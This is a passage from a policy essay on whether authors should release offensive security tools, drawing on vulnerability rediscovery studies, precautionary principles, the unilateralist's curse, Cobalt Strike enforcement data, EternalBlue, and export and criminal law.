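These figures correct a July 2017 estimate by Herr and colleagues that people independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but some of the reports labeled this way came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw again, or from one person reporting it twice. The revised version, published in October, also dropped a thought experiment about flaws held by intelligence agencies, and with it the suggestion that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of zero-days detected in use.

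Much of the remaining gap exists because the studies observed different groups of people. RAND studied flaws that professionals had found for use in attacks and kept secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that these professionals search in different places and use different methods from people who report flaws to vendors. Many people who report flaws run similar automated tests on the same popular programs, so they find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues deliberately counted Google's testing system as one of the finders when an outsider found the same flaw.

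The studies also looked for rediscoveries over different periods. The RAND researchers could detect one at any time before their data ended. Herr and colleagues could usually detect one only between the first report and the public fix, because few people report a flaw after that. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues would probably have found even higher rates over a longer period.

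Neither study could include people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both probably underestimate how often attackers know about a flaw that someone else is about to publish. As a small check, Herr and colleagues mention that of five serious flaws in the NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers, outsiders had already found one in use and patched it. The researchers warn against relying on this 20% figure because nobody knows how the leaked tools compare with the rest of the agency's collection.

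Both studies also predate AI models that search for flaws. The PHP case became famous partly because several organisations found the same flaw, so it does not show how often this happens in general. But 6% a year is probably too low now for popular open-source software.

Even at 22%, most flaws in these studies had no recorded second finder, so the reply looks weak for an exploit that targets one unknown flaw. But an attacker trying to break into a company does not need that particular flaw. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The developers in their study took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit. So an attacker may well have had an equivalent capability even if nobody else would have found the flaw.

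### States, criminal groups and opportunists

Marginal uplift depends on how good an equivalent the attacker already has available. A well-funded state agency can already buy or build what it needs, so it mostly saves time and gets better cover. An organised criminal group mainly saves money. An opportunist, someone with little skill who attacks whatever is easy to reach, may gain the ability to attack at all.

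Suppose attackers use a new public framework in 600 intrusions a year. The invented figures below compare this with what would have happened if its author had kept it private.

| Attacker | Intrusions using the framework | Would have happened anyway | Added intrusions | Damage per intrusion | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 50 | 48 | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Criminal groups | 400 | 350 | 50 | $1 million | $50 million |
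| Opportunists | 150 | 50 | 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| All | 600 | 448 | 152 | | $62 million |

In this example, intrusions using the framework do $653 million of damage, more than ten times the damage added by its release. The objection that attackers would have managed anyway holds for 96% of the state intrusions but only a third of the opportunists'. However, most of the added damage comes from criminal groups, and little from opportunists. The objection holds for most of the criminal groups' intrusions too, but the rest do a lot of harm. The example leaves out attacks that the framework helped defenders prevent and further attacks paid for with the money it saved attackers.

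The reply is strongest for states because they have staff, budgets and secret tools of their own. Even so, a state's alternative to a public tool is not always as good. Bejtlich believes that public researchers now match or surpass many of the leading groups. If so, even a spy agency can learn from what they publish. Hilt and Zahravi add that free tools let poorer governments take up hacking that they could not otherwise afford. Thompson cited the use of Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz by APT33, a group that researchers link to Iran. The group's use of free tools does not prove that it needed them, but the reply is less convincing for a small agency than for the NSA or its Russian and Chinese counterparts.

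Without a public tool, criminal groups would often develop or buy a replacement. daniel-infosec accepts this but points out that they would have to pay for it with money they could have spent on something else. Litvak likewise told The Daily Swig that gangs have a stronger motive than governments to use public tools, because gangs have to stretch their resources further. How much a missing tool would slow them down depends on the price of the alternative. A gang that can buy a good password stealer on a forum gains little from a free one. A full control framework takes longer to build. Litvak singled out such frameworks and remote access tools as having doubtful benefits, because they contain everything an intruder needs for the next break-in.

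The reply is weakest for opportunists, who cannot write a framework and may not have the money or contacts to buy one. The people in Litvak's lowest group, who pasted code they did not understand, are very unlikely to have invented it themselves. However, a new tool helps opportunists only if it is better or easier to use than the free ones they already have. Another framework with the same functions as Metasploit and Empire adds little, even for a beginner, but a simple program that automates something previously difficult could help a great deal.

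## What a precautionary principle says about release

Public tools help both attackers and defenders, but nobody has measured which effect is larger. A tool's author still has to decide whether to release it openly or restrict access, and the usual advice is to be cautious. Several principles are called precautionary, and they can lead to different decisions about the same tool.

Waypoint is an invented program that starts with one employee's stolen password. It finds every machine the password opens, collects more passwords there, and repeats this until it controls the company's network. It exploits careless settings, which no vendor can patch, but a company that runs it on its own network learns which settings to change. Its author, a researcher at a small security firm, does not know whether publishing it would prevent more break-ins than it would cause.

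### Weak and strong versions

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every precautionary principle. The damage condition is the kind of harm that counts. The knowledge condition is how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what people should do when both conditions are met. Changing any of the three produces a different principle.

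| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Advice on Waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures | The author may publish, but can't skip writing detection rules just because nobody has proved that criminals would use the tool |
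| Strong (Wingspread conference, 1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity | The author withholds Waypoint until there is good evidence that release is safe |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | The catastrophe is merely possible | Do whatever would avoid it | The author withholds Waypoint because it might help someone shut down a power grid |

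The Rio and Wingspread texts are about health and the environment, so applying them to software requires reading them somewhat broadly. They are easier to apply to ransomware in a hospital, which threatens patients' health, than to stolen card numbers.

Turner and Hartzell point out that the Rio version is very weak, since an author who takes no precautions still complies if the excuse is something other than uncertainty. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks it is stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Steel reads it as a limit on how people may make decisions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so if it leads to inaction whenever they are unknown, people should use another method.

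The Wingspread version requires Waypoint's author to show that release is safe to some threshold short of certainty, but the text does not set that threshold. This burden also gives the author a reason to test whether common security products detect Waypoint. If critics had to prove the tool dangerous instead, the author might prefer not to know the result of such a test.

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle resembles a reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case unbelief leads to eternal punishment. The reply is that a god might instead punish people for believing out of fear. Likewise, publishing Waypoint might help a saboteur black out a city, but without it a power company might fail to find the saboteur's way in. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, the principle rules out both publishing and withholding.

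In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) extends this objection to strong precaution in general. Regulation can take away benefits, as when slow drug approval keeps a useful medicine from patients. It can also create substitute risks, as when a ban on nuclear power leads a country to burn more coal. Withholding Waypoint could do both, because companies would leave careless settings in place and intruders might write a private equivalent that no security product recognises. The strong principle therefore forbids withholding as well as release.

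Sunstein suggests that people miss this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. News reports would name Waypoint if attackers used it in a break-in, but they would have no reason to mention it after a break-in it could have prevented.

Defenders of precaution reply that most versions apply only to severe harm, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answer works for asbestos but not for Waypoint, whose author cannot tell which risk is larger. Steel's own version does better. It requires consistency, so the principle must not forbid the same precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, it favors the least burdensome.

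Suppose Waypoint's author counts only harms that similar tools have already caused or prevented, and aims to keep intruders from using Waypoint undetected. Withholding it permanently would probably fail the consistency test, because defenders have suffered from attacks they had no means to rehearse. Sending it to antivirus companies a month before publication would probably pass, and has few drawbacks. However, under Steel's principle the author chooses the safety target, and a stricter target could still rule out publication.

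Precaution also covers more than withholding. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm that occurs, and repairing it afterwards. For Waypoint, these could mean keeping it private, supplying it only to vetted testers, publishing it with detection rules, and preparing a program that removes it from victims' machines. These measures burden different people. Withholding Waypoint is easy for its author but leaves companies exposed, while writing a removal program takes the author's time.

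### Worst cases and regret

Some philosophers turn precaution into a decision rule that works without probabilities. The invented figures below give the damage from this kind of attack over five years. If the author withholds Waypoint, intruders keep doing the same work by hand.

| | Attackers adopt Waypoint faster | Defenders adopt Waypoint faster |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | $100 million | $10 million |
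| Withhold | $60 million | $60 million |

The *maximin* rule selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. It favors withholding, which would cost $60 million at worst, compared with $100 million for publishing. The *minimax regret* rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. It favors publishing, which could cost up to $40 million more than withholding, while withholding could cost up to $50 million more than publishing. Each rule has supporters who regard it as the proper form of precaution.

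The maximin choice can also change when someone thinks of another danger. Suppose a criminal gang might build a tool like Waypoint, and the damage would be $120 million if defenders had never seen such a tool but $90 million if they had. Withholding now has the worst possible outcome, so publishing becomes the maximin choice.

Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could turn out unacceptably badly, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Waypoint meets the first and perhaps the last. It fails the second, because companies facing $60 million of damage would care a great deal about cutting it to $10 million. Gardiner's rule doesn't suit a tool like Waypoint, though it would suit one that could disable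 hospitals across a country and would do little for defenders.

The author could also treat the two cases as equally likely. Publishing would then cost $55 million on average, slightly less than withholding. Sven Ove Hansson calls such reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats an uncertain world like a casino with known odds. The objection is fair, but the calculation does show how much the choice depends on the assumed odds, since withholding becomes better once the chance that attackers adopt Waypoint faster exceeds about 56%.

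### Keeping the choice open

An author who withholds Waypoint today can still publish it next year, but publishing it cannot be undone. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) uses the economic idea of *option value* to explain why this matters. Someone who expects to learn more later should be willing to give up something now to keep a choice open.

Suppose Waypoint's author lends it to trusted companies for a year and learns for certain whether attackers or defenders would adopt it faster. The damage that year is $12 million, the same as under withholding. If attackers would be faster, the author never publishes, and the five-year total is $60 million. If defenders would be faster, the author publishes after the trial, and the remaining four years add $8 million, making the total $20 million. With both cases equally likely, the average is $40 million, compared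 with $55 million for publishing at once, so the option to wait is worth $15 million.

That figure holds only if the trial settles whether to publish. If the author learns nothing and publishes anyway, the average rises to $56 million, so the year was wasted. A trial with trusted companies would show how quickly defenders change their settings, but much less about how criminals would use the program. The trial is worth running only if the author decides beforehand which results would lead to publication.

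The delay also does harm. If defenders would have been faster, the year's wait cost them $10 million. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since nobody can get time back. A company that went bankrupt during the trial will not recover when Waypoint comes out. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for a short delay with a definite purpose, but a poor reason to withhold a tool indefinitely.

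Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility concerns losses that differ in kind, such as the extinction of a species. Insurance can pay to replace a company's ruined servers, but no payment can make a patient's published psychiatric notes private again. If Waypoint would mostly expose secrets like these, the dollar figures leave out part of the harm.

How permanent a release is also depends on the tool. Most conventional tools lose some of their usefulness as systems change, whereas a downloaded AI model can become more useful as people build better software around it. Withholding can become irreversible too, because if a rival publishes a similar program first, Waypoint's author loses the chance to prepare defenders before attackers have such a program.

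### A duty not to supply the means

The arguments so far compare outcomes. Seumas Miller instead defends a duty, called the *no means to harm* principle, in his chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Under this principle, people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm, whether or not they intend it. The chapter is about biological research, and its examples include germ warfare and the atomic bombs dropped on Japan.

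Waypoint's author can foresee misuse but may doubt that a series of company break-ins counts as "great harm". The author could also say that the criminal is responsible. Miller accepts that responsibility may shrink when another person directly causes the harm, and may disappear when the harm is improbable, far off and many people removed. This excuse is weak for Waypoint because misuse is likely to happen soon and the criminal is the only person between the author and the victim.

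Miller also gives an example relevant to the argument that attackers would manage anyway. Five men each stab a sixth, who dies. Each is fully responsible, although no single stabbing was necessary or sufficient for the death. By analogy, adding one more tool to a criminal's collection would not be innocent merely because the others would have been enough. But unlike the five men, who share an aim, a tool's author normally does not share the criminal's. Miller allows that someone who makes one small contribution among many may bear only minimal responsibility, which seems closer to Waypoint's case.

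This duty can also conflict with other duties. University scientists have a responsibility to gain knowledge for the good of humanity, and Waypoint's author may have some duty to companies that need help. The principle rules out ignoring foreseeable misuse, but it does not determine how much benefit would justify the risk.

### Building the limits in

Value-sensitive design, as Happe and colleagues apply it, builds authorisation and accountability into the tool itself instead of relying on the user's good intentions. Waypoint could require digitally signed permission from the network's owner before starting. It could also prompt a person to approve each new machine, never copy files out of the network, and keep a record that the owner can inspect.

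These limits would prevent accidents by honest testers. They would also stop a thief from using Waypoint if it ran only on the author's servers. If the author publishes the source code, anyone can delete the signature check, so value-sensitive design tends to favour constrained deployment. Transparency is also a value in this approach, and publishing the code would provide it. A hosted Waypoint could provide some transparency by giving each customer a full record of what it did on their network.

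Happe and colleagues also apply the medical maxim "first, do no harm". They would withhold a tool that helps malicious use significantly more than it helps defence. This test is reasonable when a tool's effects are known. Waypoint's author does not know its effects, so the maxim does not solve the earlier problem of choosing under uncertainty.

### Oversight borrowed from biology

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to publish dangerous knowledge. Selgelid (2016), in a white paper on risky virus research, recounts disputes over a 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and over two 2012 studies that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics said that full publication would give terrorists a recipe, while supporters thought the benefits outweighed the danger. A US advisory board at one point recommended publishing the ferret studies without the details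 needed to repeat them, but both eventually appeared in full.

Oversight of *dual-use research*, meaning research that others could misuse, aims to have outsiders review risky work before a scientist starts or publishes it. Happe and colleagues propose similar boards for security research. They also want publishers to require an assessment of how much a tool helps attackers and defenders, what safeguards it has, whether anyone can reverse its release, and how easily people can run it. Waypoint's author would have to answer these questions before presenting the program at a conference.

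Oversight has less effect on software than on biology. A terrorist with a paper on bird flu still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it, so leaving out the method creates an obstacle. Waypoint works as soon as someone downloads it. Removing its most dangerous functions would help, but it would also remove much of what testers want. But a company can change its settings within days of learning about Waypoint, while the human immune system can't be changed that quickly.

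A recent American policy on pathogen research shows how hard it is to write precautionary rules. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment and sends other projects that might qualify to an independent board. Violators can lose their funding and receive no new federal life-science grants for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

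A vague rule for hacking tools could catch harmless password checkers. It could also miss Waypoint, because rules attached to research grants don't apply to a private firm. The White House wants to cover privately funded biology research too, but Congress would have to pass new legislation.

### Asking about the consequences

Many practitioners decide case by case. Caudill, in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, a 2020 essay by the security researcher Adam Caudill, recommends judging a release by its effects on everyone's happiness, with the author's own interests counting no more than anybody else's. Good intentions do not make a harmful release right. Caudill lists questions to ask first:

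- Could an attacker of average skill exploit the weakness without the tool?
- Is there a patch, and have users had time to install it?
- If there is no patch, would release bring one sooner, or can users protect themselves another way?
- Can users tell whether they are affected without the tool?
- Would withholding it give them a false sense of security?
- How likely are attackers to use it?

For Waypoint, some of the answers favor restricting access and others favor release. An average attacker could not do the same work quickly, there will never be a patch, and criminals would very probably use the program. But companies can protect themselves by changing settings, and many will not know which ones to change until they run a tool like this. Caudill does not say how to weigh these answers against each other.

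Caudill once published the mistakes he had found in the encryption of a piece of ransomware. Victims could use them to recover their files, but the criminals could use them to improve the next version. He expected the article to do more good than harm, but says he is still not sure that publishing it was ethical.

Caudill also remarks that ten security researchers asked where to draw the line would give at least ten answers. He takes this as a reason for each of them to think more carefully, but their disagreement also creates a problem that careful individual thinking doesn't solve.

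### Ten developers and one release

Suppose ten developers have independently written programs like Waypoint, and that releasing one would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the matter honestly and has a 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, a release has a true value *V* to society, and each of *N* developers estimates *V* with a random error. A developer releases if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative and *p* is the chance that one developer wrongly thinks it positive, the chance of a release is:

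1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* at 10%, this comes to 41% for five developers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. The group releases too often even though no member is biased towards release, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The 65% figure assumes that one release is enough to cause the harm, that the developers care only about the common good, and that their errors are independent. Real developers read the same blogs and attend the same conferences, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, however many developers there were. But self-interest could raise the chance. Miller observes that scientists compete for status and firms for profit, and that a firm may go ahead because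 it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. If the wish for recognition raised each developer's chance of a wrong release to 20%, the chance of at least one wrong release would be 89%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this. One is for the developers to share and discuss their evidence, although telling nine strangers about Waypoint may reveal much of what the author hoped to keep private. Another is for each developer to adjust for the curse separately, by estimating the release's value on the assumption that all the others have judged it harmful, and acting only if it still looks good. In the paper's worked example, someone in a group of four should require an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

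Waypoint's author estimated that publishing it would save $5 million on average, a very thin margin. If nine other developers had written similar programs and kept them private, their decisions would be a reason to think the estimate was too high. But the author may not know whether any such programs exist, and if none do, the absence of other releases is not evidence against the estimate.

The third way is for developers to let the group decide and comply even if they disagree. They could follow an existing rule, hold a vote, or do what they think a vote would favor. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until the Asilomar conference set guidelines the following year.

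### When the gatekeeper is wrong

The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a release. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution that the rest think worthwhile. The table compares four arrangements for ten developers, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a tool in either direction.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful tool comes out | Chance that a useful tool stays private |
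|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One chosen developer | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A single gatekeeper is much better at stopping harmful releases than a rule that lets anyone release, but wrongly withholds one useful tool in ten. A gatekeeper who consistently misjudged one kind of tool would do worse, because it would repeat the same mistake with every tool of that kind. Requiring everyone's consent is no safer overall than letting anyone release, because it replaces harmful releases with wrongly withheld useful tools. Majority voting does best by far, though much of its advantage depends on the voters' errors being independent.

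Voting also raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means. Developers who consider programs like Waypoint harmful mostly don't write them, so the ten who did are probably more favourable than the profession as a whole. The companies that Waypoint could protect or damage also have a claim to be heard, but such a vote would exclude most of them because they have never written a hacking tool.

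A more basic objection is that people who ignored the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a larger group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone can do good where people are too deferential. Computer security researchers may have been too deferential before Bugtraq broke the custom of secrecy. Today a researcher can build a reputation by publishing a tool like Waypoint, so researchers are less likely to be too deferential.

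## Restricting conventional tools by sale, law and platform rules

Refusing someone a tool achieves little if they can get it elsewhere. To work, a restriction must keep out the people it targets, let in the people it is meant to serve, and withstand theft, because one stolen copy can supply everyone who was refused.

Theft matters most when customers receive copies. Suppose 20 criminals try to buy a program and the seller's checks catch each one with 90% probability, so two get through on average. If the seller runs the program on its own machines, those two can use it until the seller notices. If the seller ships copies, the chance that at least one criminal gets a copy is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, and that criminal can pass it to the rest. Checks that catch 99% would cut this to 18%. But honest customers lose copies too. If each of 1,000 customers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of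 a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%.

### Selling Cobalt Strike to approved buyers

Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Red teams use it to imitate serious intruders, so Fortra wants it to closely resemble real malware. The company checks every order and trial request for warning signs and assesses whether the buyer has a plausible use for the product. It screens foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties and reports all foreign sales to the government. Trial copies are worse at evading defences than licensed copies, which put a customer identifier, or watermark, in the files they generate.

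The checks did stop some people. Mudge, writing for the original seller, Strategic Cyber LLC, describes a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The company refused because it could not see why the department would need the product. It then received a follow-up email in strange English from "Minolta Copier", and the staff concluded that someone had hacked the department's printer.

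Richer criminals could get around the checks. In 2021 the ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 to get a valid licence, according to leaked chats described by Krebs on Security (2022). About half apparently paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang, so vetting roughly doubled the price. But Conti took in at least $180 million that year, and the purchase cost only about 0.03% of its revenue.

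Most criminals did not need a licence because they could use pirated copies. Britain's National Crime Agency says these have become the usual choice for network intrusions since the mid-2010s, partly because the training guides and videos made for legal customers also helped criminals with little skill. Conti may have paid because it wanted a current version. In 2022 Google wrote detection rules for 34 cracked or malicious versions, and its engineer Greg Sinclair said these were typically at least one release behind the product on sale, TechTarget reported. Vetting did not stop criminals from using the tool, though it may have given paying testers a short lead over most of them.

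Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also says attackers used a cracked copy when they shut down most of the Irish health service's computers in 2021. As with Empire and Mimikatz, these figures count uses of the tool, not attacks that would have failed without it.

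The vetting also excluded some legitimate users. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* gives the price as $3,500 a year and says the controls made the program hard to get for both criminals and organisations outside the United States. Fortra's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that Microsoft once tried to buy a copy for its investigators to study, but Fortra refused.

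Sellers of rival products have had similar problems. According to Spamhaus, which tracks the servers criminals use, a cracked version of Brute Ratel leaked in 2022, two years after the product first appeared. The British company MDSec is stricter with its framework, Nighthawk. It does not let prospective customers install trial copies, which tend to leak. It also sets a price and a minimum number of seats that only established red teams are likely to accept. This makes vetting easier but excludes the small consultancies in the fairness argument.

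### What the court order and the police achieved

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group where healthcare organisations share warnings, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The suit targeted 16 unidentified people, including members of Conti and other ransomware gangs, according to SecurityWeek. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the order let the three partners notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline.

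Fortra supplied more than 200 illegitimate watermarks that it had linked to 3,500 servers. The case also rested partly on copyright, because the pirates had copied and altered the companies' code. Restricted sale had not kept the program from criminals, but it left an owner who could trace copies and sue over them. The developers of Sliver, an open-source competitor, cannot sue a criminal just for copying it, because the licence lets anyone do that.

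In June 2024 the National Crime Agency led a week of action against 690 instances of pirated Cobalt Strike in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In early 2025 Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It also reported that, once someone had detected a server, taking it offline took under a week on average for American servers and under two weeks for servers in all countries.

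Fortra gave no totals to support the 80% figure, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Independent counts of control servers show a slower decline. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q4 2023* even recorded a 26% rise in that quarter, well after the court order.

| Period | Cobalt Strike control servers |
|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 |
| July to December 2024 | About 3,750 |
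| January to June 2025 | 4,107 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 |

Spamhaus's server count fell sharply in early 2024, then rose for a year after the police operation. In the first half of 2025, when Fortra announced an 80% drop, Spamhaus found only 27% fewer servers than in late 2023. The figures could both be right, because one cracked copy can run on many servers and Fortra's comparison started earlier. Faster takedowns may even have raised the server count, since a gang that loses a server can set up another.

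Cobalt Strike's steepest drop came in 2026. Spamhaus leaves open whether it reflects enforcement, a change of tools or both. Over the same period, Sliver's count rose from 1,904 to 3,008, an increase equal to almost half of Cobalt Strike's decline. The combined count for the testing frameworks among Spamhaus' 20 most common malware families fell by 22%, less than the 30% fall in criminal control servers of every kind. Some of the longer decline was also unrelated to the court case, since Beacon's share of Mandiant's investigations had already almost halved, to 15%, in 2022, before the lawsuit.

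Enforcement probably made pirated Cobalt Strike less attractive to criminals, but they could switch to a free program that did the same job, so it is much less clear that enforcement reduced break-ins.

### EternalBlue and the FireEye theft

The NSA had no customers who might leak its tools, but it still lost control of them. It had reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for auction, and in January 2017 they advertised a set for Windows, two months before Microsoft patched the flaw. The WannaCry worm, which spread using EternalBlue, later disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England.

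The patch had been out for a month when the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, so WannaCry succeeded mainly because many computers had not been patched. But keeping the flaw secret had done harm before the theft by leaving everyone's computers vulnerable for years. At the rate Ablon and Bogart measured, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that an outsider would find and disclose such a flaw within five years, and an outsider who kept quiet could have used it unnoticed.

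Secret tools can also get out without a theft, because every use against a skilled target risks revealing them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

In 2020, state hackers stole private red-team tools from FireEye, where Andrew Thompson worked. On 8 December the company announced the theft and published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules for detecting the tools. It also listed 16 known flaws that the tools exploited, so that system owners could patch those first. None of the tools relied on a zero-day.

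No major attack with the stolen tools has become public. FireEye's countermeasures may be part of the reason, but the thieves, whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence, also had good tools of their own and never posted FireEye's online. FireEye could speak openly more easily than the NSA because patches already existed, whereas a public warning about EternalBlue before March 2017 would have pointed attackers to an unpatched flaw. Anyone who keeps a private framework can still prepare a similar response by writing detection rules before a theft occurs.

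### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls connected with "intrusion software". They were mainly concerned about companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

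The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections in order to extract data or run outside commands. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, but not the software itself, because that would have made it awkward to carry an infected laptop across a border. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it. This caused most of the trouble, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw is technology for developing intrusion software.

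In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required a licence to export offensive security tools and related technical information to any country except Canada. A researcher in Texas might have needed one to tell a German company how to break into its own product. US law can also treat telling a foreign colleague in the same office as an export. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn HP withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest, meant to get flaws reported and fixed, because of the legal complications.

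Happe and colleagues recount that, after the backlash, the United States declined to implement the controls as written and their scope was narrowed. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The American version took effect in 2022, with an exception that covers most ordinary security work.

The Wassenaar controls have also exempted software in the public domain from the start. A company that sold Waypoint abroad might need a licence for each customer, but it could post the source code publicly without one. The law therefore restricts a seller who chooses customers carefully more than someone who publishes a tool without checking who gets it. Separate US restrictions had a similar effect on Metasploit. Its owner, Rapid7 (2015), listed common mistakes that led it to deny people outside the United States and Canada licence keys for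 the Pro and Community editions, but anyone could still download the open-source framework.

EU Regulation 2021/821 keeps the list of controlled items and adds a rule for unlisted products designed for covert surveillance of people. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authorities. Most tools for testing networks fall outside the rule because they are not designed to spy on individuals.

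Rules like these can be enforced against a company with premises and sales records. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which made spyware once sold by Gamma, with selling it to Turkey without a licence. But licensing also depends on the officials who grant and withdraw licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only the following year, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers. Nor do these rules affect a criminal who downloads a framework at home.

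### Criminal law in Germany and Britain

Legislators can also criminalise making or distributing hacking tools. It is hard to define the offence without including penetration testers, who do the same things with the same software. Germany and Britain approached this problem differently.

| | Germany: section 202c of the Criminal Code | Britain: section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|
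| In force since | 2007 | 2008 |
| What it covers | Programs whose purpose is a crime such as unauthorised access to data | Any "article", including any program or data |
| Required state of mind | The person is preparing such a crime, their own or someone else's | The person intends a computer crime, or supplies the article believing it is likely to be used in one |
| Publishing Waypoint for testers while expecting some criminals to use it | Probably lawful, since its purpose is testing | An offence on a literal reading |

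The German law alarmed researchers because nearly any password cracker could seem to have a criminal purpose. The developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, stopped work on it in Germany. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court removed much of the doubt by ruling that the law does not cover a program merely because it can be used for crime. The developer must have written it for that purpose, and there must be outward evidence of the purpose, such as the program's design or advertising. The court also said that testers who have the owner's permission are not preparing a crime.

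The British wording puts authors who have thought about misuse at greater legal risk than those who never have, because it depends on what the author believes. Waypoint's author, who has gone through Caudill's questions, believes that criminals will very probably use the program. Guidance for prosecutors reduces this risk by listing wide availability and substantial legitimate use as factors to consider. These factors protect Metasploit better than a new tool with no established users, and the author still depends on a prosecutor's judgement.

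Both laws work better against people who openly serve criminals. In 2018 a British court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years for computer misuse and money laundering. He had sold software that disguised malware and run a service that let customers test whether antivirus products would detect it. His sales and customers made his purpose fairly clear, which is seldom the case when someone releases a framework to everyone.

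### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched four flaws in Exchange, its email server, that a Chinese group was already exploiting. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, saying that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

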